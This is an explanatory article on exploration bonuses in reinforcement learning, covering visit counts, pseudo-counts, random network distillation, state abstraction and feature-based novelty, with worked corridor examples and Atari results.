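# Goal-relevant novelty: weighting new states by their relevance to an agent's reward

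## What does an exploration bonus pay for?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. When rewards are rare, designers often add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching states the agent knows little about. Goal-relevant novelty is the idea that this bonus should depend on differences that matter to the task, such as a newly found key, and not on others, such as changed traffic outside the window.

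A state is the situation the agent is in at one moment, and an action is one of the moves open to it there. After each action the agent finds itself in a new state and receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward for every step of delay:

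V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ is the reward for the one after it, and E is the average over random outcomes. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest value.

### A corridor with a key and a door

Suppose an agent starts at position 5 in a corridor with ten positions, with a key at position 1 and a locked door at position 10. The agent has three actions: step left, step right, and "use", which picks up the key at position 1, opens the door at position 10 if the agent has the key, and otherwise does nothing. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Everything else gives 0. A display on the wall changes to a random number from 1 to 50 after every action, but the number affects nothing.

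A state consists of the agent's position, whether it holds the key, and the number on the display, which makes 10 × 2 × 50 = 1,000 states. Without the display there would be 20. The shortest solution takes 15 actions, so with γ = 0.9 the starting state has a value of 0.9¹⁴, about 0.23, whatever number the display shows.

The reward in this corridor is sparse. It is zero almost everywhere, so the agent has nothing to learn from until the door first opens. The simplest remedy is to act at random until that happens, which takes 285 actions on average. This works because a wrong action doesn't end the attempt. If it did, an agent choosing at random among three actions would make the right 15 choices about once in 14 million attempts (3¹⁵).

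In larger tasks, rewards are seldom so easy to find. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a standard test of exploration, a player has to get past deadly obstacles to reach rewards that lie hundreds of steps apart. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested an agent in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal. The agent never found the goal without a bonus, but with one it typically learned to reach it every time.

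A designer could instead give the agent small rewards along the way, but Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, point out that this usually takes expert knowledge and often goes wrong. To reward each step towards a goal in a maze, for instance, the designer must already know the shortest path, which is what the agent was supposed to find.

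### Counting visits

The classical bonus depends on the visit count N, the number of times the agent has been in a state or has taken a given action there. In *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, Strehl and Littman (2008) analysed an agent that adds β/√N to its estimate of each reward, where the constant β scales the bonus.

The square root comes from the statistics of averages. Suppose a slot machine pays something between 0 and 1, and the agent estimates its mean payoff from N pulls. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2Nε²). Set that bound equal to some small δ and solve for ε:

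ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

Everything in this expression except N is constant, so the margin of error has the form β/√N, and halving it takes four times as many pulls. The estimate plus the margin is the highest mean payoff that is still plausible given the evidence. An agent that always picks the machine with the highest sum either does well or collects data that will correct its estimate. Researchers call this strategy optimism in the face of uncertainty.

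A bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√N can leave the agent stuck with a worse choice. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, considered two slot machines, one with a random payoff and one with a fixed payoff slightly below the first one's average. A few unlucky early pulls make the better machine look worse, and the bonus may never be large enough to make the agent try it again. Kolter and Ng proved that in some tasks such an agent stays suboptimal for an unbounded number of steps with a probability above 0.15. Their own method still uses a faster-shrinking bonus, β/(1 + N). It explores much less and comes close to the best that an agent could do given its prior beliefs, but it sometimes misses the truly best policy.

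If the agent spreads 2,000 actions evenly over the corridor's 1,000 states, it visits each state twice, and the bonus is β/√2, or about 0.71β. If it counted only the 20 combinations of position and key, the same actions would give each combination 100 visits, and the bonus would be 0.1β. Including the display in the count keeps the bonus about seven times too high, and the agent needs fifty times as much experience to bring it down to the same level.

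With five independent displays instead of one, the corridor would have 6.25 billion states, and an agent that sees through a camera may never receive the same image twice. Nearly every state's visit count then stays at zero. Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, explains that nearly all states therefore get the same bonus throughout training, so the bonus no longer steers the agent, and a state that closely resembles a familiar one is still treated as completely unknown.

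### Counts for states the agent has never visited

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got around this with a density model, a statistical model that assigns a probability to each possible observation and adjusts those probabilities as observations come in. Let ρ be the probability that the model assigns to an observation now, and ρ′ the probability it would assign after one more sighting of that same observation. In a plain tally, where the observation has come up N times out of M, these would be

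ρ = N/M and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(M + 1).

Bellemare and colleagues imposed the same two equations on any density model and treated N and M as unknowns. The first equation gives M = N/ρ. Putting that into the second and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more sighting barely changes the model's probability for an observation, the denominator is small and the pseudo-count is large. For a plain tally, the formula returns the true count. For example, an observation seen 3 times in 10 has ρ = 3/10 and ρ′ = 4/11, which gives exactly 3. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) works through a model that starts every tally at one instead of zero. Its pseudo-count is the true count plus one, so an observation that has never occurred has a pseudo-count of one.

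The formula becomes useful when the model generalises. Suppose a density model of the corridor multiplies the frequencies of position, key and display. After 100 observations the agent has been at position 4 twenty times and has seen the number 31 twice, but never the two together, and it has never held the key. The exact count for "position 4, no key, display 31" is therefore zero. The model gives ρ = 0.20 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.004 and ρ′ = 21/101 × 1 × 3/101, about 0.0062, so the pseudo-count is about 1.8. It is above zero because the agent has been in similar states.

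The same model also shows a weakness of the bonus, which is as large for a new number on the display as for picking up the key. When the agent first picks up the key, the frequency for "key held" is zero, so the pseudo-count is zero. The same is true of the number 17 when the display first shows it. Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which comes to 0.5 in both cases.

Pseudo-counts worked well enough in practice to influence later research. Bellemare and colleagues tested them on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The cars were in different places at each crossing, so the screen varied, but the pseudo-count for reaching the far side still started near zero and rose with the number of crossings. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agent learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, when most published agents scored close to zero.

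But density models are awkward to use because they must produce proper probabilities, raise the probability of whatever they have just seen, and update exactly once per visit. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) avoids them by estimating counts from coin tosses. Each time the agent visits a state, the method tosses a coin worth +1 or −1 and trains a neural network to predict the toss from the state. The network's best prediction is the average of that state's tosses. The average of N tosses has an expected square of 1/N, so the squared output, averaged over several coins, estimates the inverse of the visit count. On a grid with known visit counts, this estimate was accurate, while a neural density model gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times.

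### Paying for prediction error

A second family of bonuses rewards surprise instead of using counts. The agent predicts something, and its error is the bonus. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. Its best-known modern form is random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). It uses two neural networks. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The second, the predictor, trains on the agent's experience to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs, which is small for observations like those in the predictor's training data and larger for unfamiliar ones.

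With this bonus and no game score, the agent found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. With the game score as well, the best agent often found 22 of the 24. The bonus has no known scale, however. Lobel and colleagues found that it drops faster than 1/√N for often-visited states, where N is the number of visits, and that their counting method outperformed it by a wider margin as they added randomness to the task.

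Burda and colleagues avoided the more obvious prediction target, the next observation, because an agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict it can earn that bonus forever from anything random. This is the noisy-TV problem, named after a thought experiment in which an agent faces a screen of static. In the corridor, the best possible prediction of the next display number is wrong 49 times in 50, however long the agent trains. Because the display changes wherever the agent goes, this error adds about the same amount to the bonus everywhere and swamps the signal. If the number changed only while the agent stood at position 3, an agent rewarded only for prediction error would do best to walk there and stay.

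Random network distillation removes one cause of this. The target's output for a given observation is always the same, so the predictor can learn it, and the display stops producing a bonus once the agent has seen the 50 numbers often enough. But that depends on there being only 50. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, built a grid of 900 cells. Half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. When they fed the pixels to random network distillation, the agent kept seeing new patterns and spent 1.3% of its last 5,000 steps in the predictable half. When they changed only the state description, giving the same algorithm the agent's row and column instead, the share was 52.8%.

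Count bonuses have a milder form of this problem. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine whose alarm may or may not ring one day. At startup the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ring but leaves a display dark, or keep the display flashing random digits and colours. Over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total pseudo-count bonus skips the inspection, because the flashing display produces more of the rarer observations. That agent has no other reward, and noise can do less damage when there is a task. In a grid experiment in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with random network distillation spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent that steered towards a given goal, but the noise cut their success rates by similar amounts, about 11% and 8%.

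A bonus that filters out randomness can still reward an agent for learning things irrelevant to its goal. Bhaskara and Wang's bonus subtracts an estimate of the error that training could not remove, and it raised the share of late steps in the predictable half to 70.9%. It would soon stop rewarding the agent for watching the corridor's random display. But if the display ran through a long fixed sequence of numbers, the agent could learn that sequence, and the bonus would reward it for doing so even though the sequence opens no door. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this problem the curse of curiosity, in which an agent that gathers information indiscriminately may spend its lifetime on what is irrelevant.

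So a useful count has to ignore some details, and the choice of details matters. A count that ignores the display has 20 states to cover. One that also ignores the key has only ten, but an agent that has already explored the whole corridor would then get almost no bonus for walking it again with the key, and only that walk leads to the reward. Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues (2017) observed in *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* that states can be similar in many ways that have no bearing on the task, and proposed counting in the features an agent uses to predict value. This leaves open which differences a count should ignore, and how an agent that has never seen the door open could find out.

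## What makes a difference between two states relevant to a goal?

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player has to hop onto every cube in a pile. Each new level changes the colours on the screen but not the task. In 2015 Stadie and colleagues tested an agent on the game that earned a bonus for prediction errors. As Sasikumar recounts, the new colours made every state in the second level look unfamiliar. The agent received large bonuses everywhere and scored lower than one that explored only by taking random actions.

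Sasikumar concluded that a measure of novelty should respond to differences that are relevant to the agent's goal. For example, someone who has eaten at dozens of Chinese restaurants learns little from one more, even in a suburb they have never visited. A difference between two states is relevant if it affects the rewards the agent can obtain from them. Any other change in what the agent observes is nuisance variation.

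Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, use a precise version of this split. They divide a state into a relevant part s and a noise part ξ, and require that the probabilities for the next state separate:

p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ)

The reward may depend only on s and the action a. The display in the corridor fits this definition because its numbers appear regardless of what the agent does and never affect the agent's reward. A traffic light also changes by itself, but it doesn't fit because it determines whether the agent should drive on. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) studies features like the traffic light, which the agent cannot influence but which determine its reward.

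The definition identifies which differences we can safely ignore when counting states, but it doesn't rank the rest. The phrase "affects the rewards obtainable" can also mean at least five things.

### Five senses of relevance

In the narrowest sense, a difference between two states is relevant only if it changes the immediate reward. Of the corridor's 20 combinations of position and key, only position 10 with the key gives a reward, so the other 19 count as equivalent. These include position 1 before and after the agent picks up the key there, so a bonus based on this sense would not reward the agent for picking it up.

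A difference in value under the current policy takes later rewards into account, but it depends on how the agent behaves. If the agent always steps right, it never opens the door, so every combination has a value of 0 and no difference is relevant. A policy can also make nuisance variation relevant. Suppose an agent at the door with the key uses it only when the display shows an even number, and otherwise bumps into the door and waits for the next number. A state with an even number is worth 1. The value v of a state with an odd number satisfies v = 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × v), which gives about 0.82, so the difference in the display counts as relevant. Luo and colleagues prove that a distance based on the current policy filters out noise if the policy ignores the noise.

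Optimal value avoids this problem. It is the value of a state for an agent that acts as well as possible from there on. In the corridor, it is 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵖ at position p with the key and 0.9⁹⁺ᵖ without it, which gives 20 different values. Having the key raises the optimal value only from 0.35 to 0.39 at position 1, where the agent could pick it up with one action, but from 0.14 to 1 at the door.

Distinguishing states only by their best action is much coarser. Without the key, the best action is "left" at every position from 2 to 10. With the key, it is "right" from 1 to 9. At position 1 without the key and position 10 with it, the best action is "use". An agent that counts visits to these three groups registers no progress on the way to the key, because positions 10 and 2 without the key belong to the same group. The "use" group also contains both the state where the agent picks up the key and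 the state where it opens the door.

The last sense concerns what the agent could still learn about the reward. Suppose a second passage, as long as the first, also leads from the key to the door. With the key in hand, position 4 has the same optimal value (0.9⁶, about 0.53) and the same best action in either passage, so there is no relevant difference by the other senses. But an agent that has never entered the second passage doesn't know this, and for all it knows, the passage contains a shortcut or another reward. The difference disappears once the agent has walked through and has nothing more to find out. Decision theorists call the expected benefit of such knowledge the value of information.

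Viteri and colleagues test whether an experience can teach an agent anything. They ask whether the agent could use its existing record to simulate what it would have observed by acting differently. An agent that knows how the display works can generate random numbers from 1 to 50 by itself, but it cannot work out what is in the second passage. However, their test covers everything unknown about the environment, including facts that don't affect reward.

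### Treating several states as one

The simplest way to ignore a difference between states is to merge them, using a rule called a state abstraction. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of an agent that must reach the far end of a wide hallway. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect the best route, so an abstraction can keep only the distance along the hall.

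Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, reviewed existing abstractions and defined five types. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task made up of states, actions and rewards.) Some types use the action value Q(s, a), which is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The action value is optimal if that policy is the best one. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates optimal action values from experience. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each type guarantees. The group counts are for the corridor with its display, which has 1,000 states.

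| What merged states have in common | Groups in the corridor | Is the best plan for the merged task also best in the original? | Does Q-learning find a best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: rewards and transition probabilities | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal action values | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | 20 | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle |
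| The best action | 3 | Not always | Not always |

Four of the five types drop only the display, because all 20 combinations have different optimal values. A grid task used by Walsh and colleagues separates the types further. Each state contains two coordinates, a colour and a counter, and the colour affects only the penalty for an action that is never worth taking. The agent needs the colour and both coordinates to preserve all the optimal action values, but only the coordinates to preserve the best action and its value. One coordinate is enough to preserve the best action alone, but a plan made with only that coordinate is no longer the best.

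*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) shows how merging states that share a best action can go wrong. In its example, an agent first chooses between an action that gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 3, and an action that gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 1. The same action is best in both next states, so they are merged. The two first actions then appear to lead to the same state, so the agent takes the one with the reward of 1 and ends up with a total of 2 when it could have had 3.

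A feature can also be relevant in some states and irrelevant in others. Jong and Stone tested a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive them to one of four stops. The destination doesn't affect the best action until the passenger is in the taxi, but it affects the optimal value from the start, because each action reduces the total reward by 1 and some rides are longer.

Merging also has a practical limit. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out that an exact abstraction cannot merge any states in an environment where no two situations are exactly alike. They studied approximate similarity instead, which for an exploration bonus means measuring how different two states are.

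### A distance with weights

A feature map φ is a function that turns a state into a list of numbers φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on. In the corridor these could be the position, the key (0 or 1) and the display. Giving each feature a weight wᵢ of zero or more produces a distance between any two states:

d(s, s′) = Σᵢ wᵢ |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′)|

No term in this sum can be negative, so the distance between two states is zero exactly when they agree on every feature with a positive weight. Grouping states that are at distance zero from one another gives a state abstraction. A weight of zero on the display and positive weights on the position and the key give the same 20 groups as before. Conversely, *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) treats an abstraction as a distance that is 0 within a group and 1 between groups.

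To turn the distance into a count, let each past visit add an amount that shrinks with distance. If s₁, s₂, … are the states the agent has visited, then

N(s) = Σₜ exp(−d(s, sₜ))

A visit adds 1 to the visited state's count and less to the count of any state at a distance from it. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of pseudo-count for simulated robots, with a bell-shaped function of distance and a bonus of 1/√N. *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a constant to a similar sum and calls the result a generalised count.

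Suppose the key has a weight of 2 and the display a weight of 0.1, and let any change of number on the display count as a difference of 1. The agent has made a single visit, to a state without the key. With a bonus of β/√N, the states at the same position would now earn:

| State | Distance | Count N | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visited state | 0 | 1 | β |
| Display changed | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.05β |
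| Key changed | 2 | 0.14 | 2.72β |
| Both changed | 2.1 | 0.12 | 2.86β |

A plain visit count is zero for each of the last three states, so it does not distinguish them. The weighted count gives a high value to finding the key and almost none to the display.

These numbers depend heavily on the scale of the features. If the third feature were the displayed number itself, a change from 1 to 50 would be a distance of 4.9 and give a bonus of 11.6β, far more than the key. The bonus for the key also shrinks before the agent has ever held it. After 100 visits to the first state, the count for the same position with the key is 13.5, and the bonus has dropped to 0.27β. With a weight of 10, the bonus would still be 14.8β.

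Someone has to choose the weights, and one robotics project derived a version of them from the task. In *Poke and Strike*, Aoyama, Moura and colleagues (2025) built a robot that has one chance to hit a puck into a goal beyond its reach. Before striking, it pokes the puck to estimate physical properties such as friction. To find out how precise each estimate had to be, they first trained a striking policy in simulation with access to the true properties. They then gave it wrong values for one property at a time and measured how quickly its success rate fell. Properties that mattered more got tighter error limits, and the exploring robot earned its reward only when all its estimates were within their limits. The robot succeeded in 90% of strikes after exploring for less than 1.2 seconds on average. The alternatives either succeeded at most 40% of the time or needed further simulation and retraining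 for each new object.

The limits came from a policy that could already do the task, which an agent exploring from scratch doesn't have. Testing one property at a time also assumes that the properties affect success independently. In a simple case from Jong and Stone, such a test fails because the state contains two copies of a relevant feature. Each copy looks irrelevant while the other is there, but the agent needs at least one of them. In the corridor, this would happen if a lamp lit up whenever the agent held the key.

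### The argument for weighting

Martin and colleagues argue that an agent that works by estimating value should treat states as similar only if they share the features that determine value. If that is right, a weighted count keeps the agent from exploring differences that don't matter, without losing anything important. The argument depends on several assumptions, and each sense of relevance makes at least one of them harder to defend.

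A count-based bonus assumes that a low count means there is something left to learn. The flashing display in Viteri and colleagues' alarm example breaks this assumption, because the agent keeps earning a bonus for it despite already knowing how it works. A weight of zero solves the problem when the random feature is irrelevant to the task. But an agent can also fully understand a relevant feature and still receive a bonus for it. If relevance means what the agent could still learn about the reward, the bonus should stop once the agent has learned it, however many visits that takes.

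Sharing visits between states also assumes that what the agent learns in one of them holds for the others. States with the same model meet this condition because they have the same rewards and consequences. States with the same immediate reward or the same best action often don't. The agent can visit position 9 without the key a hundred times and learn nothing about what it will find at position 2. States with equal optimal values may not meet the condition either, because the agent can't learn what is in one passage by walking through the other.

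Fixed weights treat a feature as equally relevant in every state and at all times. But if relevance means optimal value, the corridor's key is far more relevant at the door than at position 1. If relevance means the best action, the taxi's destination is relevant only while the passenger is aboard. A designer can handle such cases by changing the feature map, for example with a feature that gives the destination only during that part of the trip. Value under the current policy is harder to accommodate, because it changes whenever the agent learns to act differently.

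The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the weights are available while the agent is still exploring. Optimal values and best actions describe the solution to the task, so an agent that knew them would not need to explore. Jong and Stone ran Q-learning on the taxi task 25 times, for about 75,000 steps each, to establish where the destination was irrelevant. Both they and Walsh and colleagues therefore look for irrelevant features in tasks the agent has already solved, and reuse the findings in similar tasks.

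People seem to learn what is relevant and what is valuable at the same time. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) cites an eye-tracking and brain-imaging experiment by Leong and colleagues, in which people's attention influenced what they learned about value and feedback redirected their attention. Martin and colleagues take the shortcut of counting states by the features used to predict value. They reason that features with no bearing on value could not predict it well. This holds for a feature map as a whole, but a map that predicts value well can still include irrelevant features, such as those for the display.

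## Can novelty be counted in the features that predict value?

Many reinforcement learning agents estimate the value of an action as a weighted sum of features:

Q(s, a) = θ₁(a)·φ₁(s) + θ₂(a)·φ₂(s) + …

A designer supplies the features φᵢ, and the agent learns a coefficient θᵢ(a) for each feature and action. What the agent learns in one state carries over to other states with the same features. Martin and colleagues proposed that familiarity should carry over in the same way. Their φ-exploration bonus uses a pseudo-count calculated from the features that predict value instead of from the raw state.

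Earlier methods described each state twice, once for value and once for novelty. For instance, Bellemare and colleagues estimated value with a neural network and novelty with a separate density model of the screen. Sasikumar reports that Bellemare and colleagues saw the density model learn much faster than the value network and suggested making the two compatible. Using one feature map for both also avoids compressing the state a second time.

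### From features to a bonus

The method starts by estimating how likely each feature is to have the value it has now. If feature i has had that value in nᵢ of the t states so far, the estimate is

ρᵢ = (nᵢ + ½) / (t + 1)

This is the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator, a rule from coding theory. The added half keeps the probability above zero for a value that has never occurred. The method then treats the features as independent and multiplies their probabilities to get the density ρ of the whole state. It computes ρ before and after recording the current state, uses the two densities to calculate the pseudo-count N, and adds β/√N to the reward.

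Martin and colleagues give an example with three features that are each 0 or 1. The agent has seen the vector (0, 1, 0) three times and nothing else. Each familiar feature value now has a probability of 3.5/4 = 7/8, and each unfamiliar one has 1/8. The vector (1, 1, 0), which the agent has never seen, therefore has a density of 1/8 × 7/8 × 7/8, or about 0.096. One sighting would raise it to 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243. With β = 0.05, the bonuses come out as follows:

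| Features | Density before | Density after | Pseudo-count | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.670 | 0.729 | 3.07 | 0.029 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.096 | 0.243 | 0.49 | 0.071 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The pseudo-count separates the last two vectors because (1, 1, 0) shares two features with the agent's experience and (1, 0, 1) shares none.

The calculation takes little compute. The amount grows with the number of features the agent has encountered so far, regardless of how many states the task has, because all the features that have never appeared can share a single estimate.

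### How the density relates to similarity

A more direct approach would compare each new state with every past one, but that gets slower as the history grows. Martin and colleagues proved that their density is linked to such a comparison. They define the similarity of two binary vectors as the share of features on which they agree. If each ρᵢ is the plain frequency nᵢ/t, then

ρ(φ) ≤ average similarity between φ and the past states

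The proof starts with the product of all M frequencies ρᵢ. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the product is no larger than its M-th root, which is their geometric mean. The geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average. The average of the frequencies is the average similarity, because nᵢ/t is the share of past states that agree with the current one on feature i.

The bound implies that a state that resembles nothing in the agent's history must have a low density, but a state with a low density can still be familiar. Suppose a state has 50 features, and each matches 90% of past states. The average similarity is 0.9, but the density is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

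Multiplying both sides by t gives a bound on a simpler pseudo-count, tρ, which the agent doesn't use. Martin and colleagues expected a similar result for the count it does use, but didn't prove one. In the example above, that count slightly exceeds the bound, since (0, 1, 0) has a pseudo-count of 3.07 and a total similarity of 3. The two counts can differ greatly when there are many features. After 1,000 states, the 50-feature state has a simple count of about 5, while the agent's count is about 179. Martin and colleagues report that the agent's count is usually larger and works better.

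### Five Atari games

Martin and colleagues tested the bonus on five Atari games that are hard to explore. They used a ready-made feature set called Blob-PROST, which records the relative positions of pairs of single-coloured blocks, for example "a green block five tiles above a blue one". It also compares positions with those five frames earlier to capture movement. The set has 114,702,400 possible yes-or-no features, though any one game produces only a small fraction of them.

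The comparison agent used the same features and learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), but explored only by occasionally taking a random action. Both agents trained for 100 million frames (80 million on Q\*bert) and then played 500 games for evaluation.

| Game | Training runs | With the bonus | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5 | 2,745.4 | 399.5 |
| Venture | 5 | 1,169.2 | 0 |
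| Frostbite | 2 | 2,770.1 | 1,394.3 |
| Q\*bert | 2 | 4,111.8 | 3,895.3 |
| Freeway | 2 | 0.0 | 29.9 |

The gains were largest in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, where rewards are sparse. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus visited up to 14 rooms, while the agent without it rarely left the first. In Venture, the player has to find the entrances to rooms in a large black area. Sasikumar observed that the empty area soon lost its novelty. A wall next to the player produced new features, so the agent then moved to the walls and followed them to an entrance.

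This is good evidence that the bonus beats random exploration in those two games, since nothing else differed between the agents. It's much weaker evidence that value features beat other ways of measuring novelty. Bellemare and colleagues' two agents both used pseudo-counts based on pixels, but one scored 3,459 on Montezuma's Revenge and the other 142. Since agents that measure novelty in the same way can score so differently, we can infer little about the features of a third agent that scored 2,745 with another learning algorithm.

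### Why the chicken stopped crossing the road

In Freeway, the chicken scores a point each time it crosses the road. The agent with the novelty bonus never crossed. It stood still and collected the bonus for new arrangements of traffic.

The bonus becomes very large when several features appear for the first time together. A feature's first appearance raises its estimated probability from ½/(t + 1) to 1½/(t + 2), roughly tripling it. If k features first appear together, the density rises about 3ᵏ-fold, and the pseudo-count is about 1/(3ᵏ − 1). With β = 0.05, one new feature gives a bonus of 0.07, three give 0.25, and six give 1.35, which is more than the one point for crossing the road. Blob-PROST often produces several new features at once, because a car in a new place changes its position relative to many other objects. The definition of the φ-exploration bonus sets no upper limit, whereas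 Bellemare and colleagues' bonus cannot exceed 0.5.

The bonus stays high even after the features have become familiar. If a state as a whole is rare but the agent has seen each of its features many times, the pseudo-count formula reduces to approximately

1/N ≈ Σᵢ (1/nᵢ − 1/t)

Late in training, a state with one uncommon feature that the agent has seen 400 times has a count of about 400 and a bonus of β/20. A state with 25 such features has a count of about 16 and a bonus of β/4. The sum does not weight features by how much they are worth, so a state with 25 uncommon details of the traffic gets a larger bonus than a state with one key.

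Traffic keeps moving wherever the chicken is, so the agent collects these bonuses whether it crosses the road or stands still. They are large enough to obscure the reward for crossing. When Sasikumar lowered β from 0.05 to 0.035, the agent's early optimism led it up the screen, and it learned quickly after its first crossing. It eventually did slightly better than random exploration.

A 30% change in one constant thus made the difference between total failure and a small gain. Sasikumar had tried values from 0.0001 to 0.5 and found 0.05 best in every game except Freeway. He had to train agents on Freeway and compare their scores to discover that it needed a different value. This method helps little if a designer needs the agent to succeed without such a search.

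### Does predicting value make a feature relevant?

Martin and colleagues argue for counting novelty in the features used to predict value, but some of those features may be irrelevant. The agent can learn coefficients near zero for them and still predict value well, just as an estimate of house prices doesn't get much worse if the data also include the colour of the seller's car.

The exploration bonus ignores those coefficients. The effect is clear in Freeway, where two agents used the same features. These features predicted value well enough for the agent that explored randomly to score 29.9, but the agent that also counted novelty in them scored zero.

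Martin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the features in Freeway are irrelevant to the best policy, and they argue that the failure supports measuring novelty in task-relevant features. It does, but it also shows that a feature map made for predicting value may not capture task relevance. Blob-PROST was a particularly weak test of relevance because its designers built one set of features for all Atari games rather than for the task in any one game.

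Sasikumar used the recoloured levels of Q\*bert to motivate the method, but they raise the same difficulty. Blob-PROST features specify colours, so a new colour scheme produces new features, and the agent should again receive large bonuses even though the task hasn't changed. The agent's score on Q\*bert was only about 6% higher than with random exploration.

A better defence of the method doesn't require every feature to be relevant. When Q\*bert changes colour, the agent's value estimates don't carry over to the new level, because they rest on coefficients for the old features. The agent is therefore uncertain about value there, even though a person would see that nothing important has changed. On this view, the count measures how much experience supports the agent's value estimates, and a rare feature deserves a bonus because its coefficient might be large.

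That defence works less well when features tend to occur together. The method treats features as independent, although Sasikumar notes that many features in Atari games are strongly correlated. If 25 features always appear together, the agent has only one thing to learn about, but the bonus counts them as 25. In the example above, this makes the bonus five times too high.

### Weighting features by their coefficients

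An obvious remedy is to give more weight to features with larger value coefficients. In the approximate formula for the pseudo-count, each term would get a weight proportional to the size of θᵢ:

1/N ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ (1/nᵢ − 1/t)

Once an agent has learned to play Freeway, the coefficients for irrelevant traffic patterns should be small, and their bonuses would almost disappear. The trouble is that the agent needs the weights before it has learned to play. Leaving aside the details of Sarsa(λ), each step changes a coefficient in proportion to the prediction error

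δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If all the coefficients start at zero and the agent has found no reward, every term in this expression is zero. The coefficients stay at zero, and so do the weights. In the corridor with the key and the door, picking up the key would earn no bonus until the agent had already opened the door. Starting from random coefficients would only make the weights random.

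A designer could set a minimum weight for every feature, but the bonus would then be the same as the unweighted one until the first reward. Training the coefficients on the reward and the bonus together would move them away from zero, but then traffic would gain weight because it had produced bonuses. Sasikumar's program learned two separate sets of coefficients, one from the game's reward and one from the bonus. Only the first set could indicate relevance to the task, and it stays at zero until the first reward.

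The problem remains after the agent finds one reward. Once an agent in Montezuma's Revenge has picked up the first key, the features that led to it have large coefficients, while those that occur only in unexplored rooms still have coefficients near zero. The weighted bonus would then send the agent back towards the key and give it no reason to enter a new room. A coefficient near zero can mean either that a feature is irrelevant or that the agent has never had a chance to learn its value.

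A more promising approach uses the agent's uncertainty about each coefficient instead of its size. Nabati, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Bellman Method*, do this with Thompson sampling, a strategy in which the agent draws a plausible set of coefficients at random and acts as if they were correct. The draws centre on the current estimates θ̂ and spread more widely where the agent has less experience:

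θ ~ Normal(θ̂, σΣ⁻¹), with Σ = λI + Σₜ φₜφₜᵀ

Here σ and λ are constants, I is the identity matrix, and the sum runs over the features φₜ of all past steps. If the agent has rarely seen a feature, its sampled coefficient can be large even when the estimate is zero, so the agent has something to try before it has found any reward. The matrix Σ also records which features occur together. If 25 features have appeared 400 times, always together, the variance of their combined value is proportional to about 1/400 instead of 25/400.

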